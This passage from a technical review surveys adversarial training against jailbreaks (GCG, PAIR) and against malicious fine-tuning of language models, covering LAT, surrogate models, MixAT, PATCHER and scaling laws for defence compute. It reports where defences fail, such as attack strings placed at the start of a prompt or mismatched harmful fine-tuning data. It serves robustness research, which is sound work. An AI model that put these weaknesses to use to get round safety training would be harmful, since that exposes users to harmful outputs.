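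The second change is to compute the attack on a smaller copy of the model, called a surrogate, and apply the result to the full model. The surrogate leaves out a quarter of the units in the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a model's weights. It keeps the units with the highest product of activation and gradient, summed over a sample of training data.

The table compares the combined method with others on IMDB, a task where the model must judge whether a film review is positive. The last three columns give trillions of operations per training step. Without a defence, GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models.

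| Training method | GCG success, Llama 8B | GCG success, Qwen 3B | GCG success, Pythia 1.4B | Compute, Llama | Compute, Qwen | Compute, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 58% | 35% | 19% | 3,750 | 331 | 162 |
| CAT | 8% | 35% | 19% | 185 | 76 | 32 |
| LAT | 2% | 10% | 14% | 167 | 66 | 29 |
| Small correction with surrogate | 15% | 26% | 33% | 140 | 39 | 20 |

LAT was more robust than R2D2 and CAT on every model and used less compute per step. R2D2 might improve with more training, but it already used 5 to 22 times as much compute per step. All the methods kept clean accuracy at 94% or higher.

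The combined method used 29.6% less compute per step than LAT on average, but the saving was 41% on Qwen, 31% on Pythia and only 16% on Llama, the largest model. GCG's success rate also rose by 13 to 19 percentage points, so the savings came with weaker robustness. Cutting LAT's attack from eight steps to four should save about a third of the compute, slightly more than the combined method's average, but He and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include this simpler option. The combined method's strongest advantage is its lower peak memory use, which fell by 57% to 74%. Training steps were 13% to 32% faster.

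The surrogate works only if it stays close to the full model. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the MLP units raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. The choice of units also mattered far more than the choice of images usually does in selective adversarial training. When a random quarter was removed, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, almost as often as with no defence.

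Success on a two-way classification task may not carry over to chat. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 paper on a related defence called PATCHER, tested LAT on a model that writes full answers. PAIR's success rate was 95.5% after ordinary safety training and 55.0% after LAT. GCG's success rate fell much less, from 53.5% to 47.0%.

### Mixing attacks and shortening them

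PAIR's success against some CAT models suggests that embedding attacks may miss weaknesses that real text can exploit. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines embedding attacks with discrete attacks in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this improves on purely continuous training and has a running time comparable to CAT and CAPO.

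Matching that running time allows few token searches. A search like the one R2D2 uses takes the equivalent of about 860 passes, while a ten-step embedding attack takes 10. Running the token search on just one example in a hundred would add an average of 8.6 passes per example, nearly doubling the compute for the attacks. The discrete attacks therefore have to be rare, computed in advance or limited to simpler methods, such as rephrasing the request.

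Another way to save compute is to train on short suffixes. Fu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the suffix length a model can resist grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length the model can resist. They support this with theory and experiments.

The saving per attack step is modest, because the model also has to process the request. For an 80-token request, shortening the suffix from 100 tokens to 10 cuts the sequence from 180 tokens to 90 and halves the compute for each GCG step. A shorter suffix also has fewer positions to search, so the attack may need fewer steps. But the rule gives only a rate of growth, so it doesn't guarantee that training on 10-token suffixes protects against 100-token ones.

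### Training against malicious fine-tuning

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also retrain it to give harmful answers. To train against this, the defender has to simulate the attacker's training, which may run for hundreds or thousands of updates. Running a new simulation for every weight update would take far too much compute, so PATCHER reuses each one:

1. Copy the model and train the copy on harmful answers for *T* steps.
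2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the attack.
3. Train the original model on safe answers for *k* updates, using the same δ throughout.
4. Repeat with a new attack.

In the third stage, the model has to give safe answers both with and without the attack added to its weights:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta)$$

Here *L* is the loss on safe answers, and α is 0.5. Each update takes two passes, one for each term, and the attack adds *T*/*k* more. With *T* = 300 and *k* = 1,000, the total is 2.3 passes per update, compared with 302 if every update ran a new attack. The measured time was 2.25 times that of ordinary safety training, close to the predicted 2.3.

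The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmful answers on three tests after an attacker had fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps.

| Updates per attack (*k*) | Passes per update | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |
| 500 | 2.6 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Reusing an attack for 500 updates instead of 200 did little harm, but 1,000 was clearly worse. As with stored perturbations for images, an old attack works as long as the weights haven't changed too much. The main experiments used 1,000 updates. Judging by these numbers, 500 would have been better, since it adds only 13% to the passes per update.

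Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Robustness improved quickly up to 300 steps, then leveled off. A simulated attack may follow a different path from the real one, so making it longer doesn't necessarily make it more realistic.

With 1,000 updates per attack, the model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers on AdvBench 18.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for ordinary safety training, and it kept its accuracy on maths problems. The protection was much weaker when the attacker used different harmful data from the defender. After fine-tuning on the Toxic-DPO dataset, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers on AdvBench 71.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training.

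### How the cost grows with model size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained classifiers built from Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models. The Pythia models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. The classifiers' tasks included spotting spam and checking whether two passwords match. In each round, the algorithm attacked 200 new examples with GCG, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. The attack grew stronger over the run, as in the attack schedules used for large image models.

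Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total, because each round took more. Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

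A company deciding whether it can afford adversarial training would compare its cost with that of training the model in the first place. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, made this comparison with Howe and colleagues' published data on eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion weights. He registered his analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. For each model, he recorded how much compute it took to bring GCG's success rate down to 10% with little loss of clean accuracy, and fitted the formula

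$$B = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where *B* is the compute needed, *N* is the number of weights and *a* is a constant. Every Pythia model trained on the same amount of text, so the compute for the original training, or pretraining, is proportional to *N*. If α is below 1, the cost of the defence grows more slowly than the cost of pretraining.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model ten times as large |
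|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Comparing word lengths | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |

On the spam task, defending a model ten times as large takes about 4 times as much compute (10^0.6). Pretraining takes 10 times as much, so the defence's share of pretraining compute falls by 60%. The largest model has 342 times as many weights as the smallest, and over that range the share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The fourfold increase agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more compute in absolute terms.

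The exponents may be too low, because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attack strengthened more slowly on the small models. This probably inflated the estimate of the compute needed to defend the small models. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a recipe, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. In the spam data, the exponent also appears to rise with size, though that trend could be chance (p = 0.06).

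The attack used in training also matters. When the models trained against random suffixes instead of GCG, none reached the 10% target at any size or amount of compute tested.

### Do small classifiers tell us about large chat models?

Researchers can study classifiers of many sizes with little compute and count their errors easily. But a spam filter has only one decision to protect, while a chat model has to refuse many kinds of harmful request without refusing harmless ones. Canale's target limits the loss of clean accuracy, but nothing in it corresponds to over-refusal. A chat model might need much more training to meet both requirements, and the extra training could scale differently with model size.

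The exponents also measure robustness to the kind of attack used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models against attack suffixes, then tested them with the attack string elsewhere in the prompt. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the string came near the end, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning. Chat models also face attacks such as PAIR, which rewrites the whole request.

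A fixed target of 10% against a fixed attack doesn't account for attackers increasing their compute too. Howe and colleagues found that when a defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before to keep succeeding 2% of the time. This held for every model size they studied on the spam task, although larger models were harder to attack overall.

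Extrapolating is also risky. A 70-billion-weight model is 27 times as large as the biggest in Canale's fit. Even if the same law holds at that size, an exponent of 0.60 would put its defence at about 0.008% of pretraining compute, and the 95% interval gives a range of roughly 0.004% to 0.015%. Howe and colleagues note that methods such as CAT and LAT find attacks with less compute than GCG, which could change the relationship. To measure the exponent for chat models, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with one recipe and set limits on both attack success and over-refusal.
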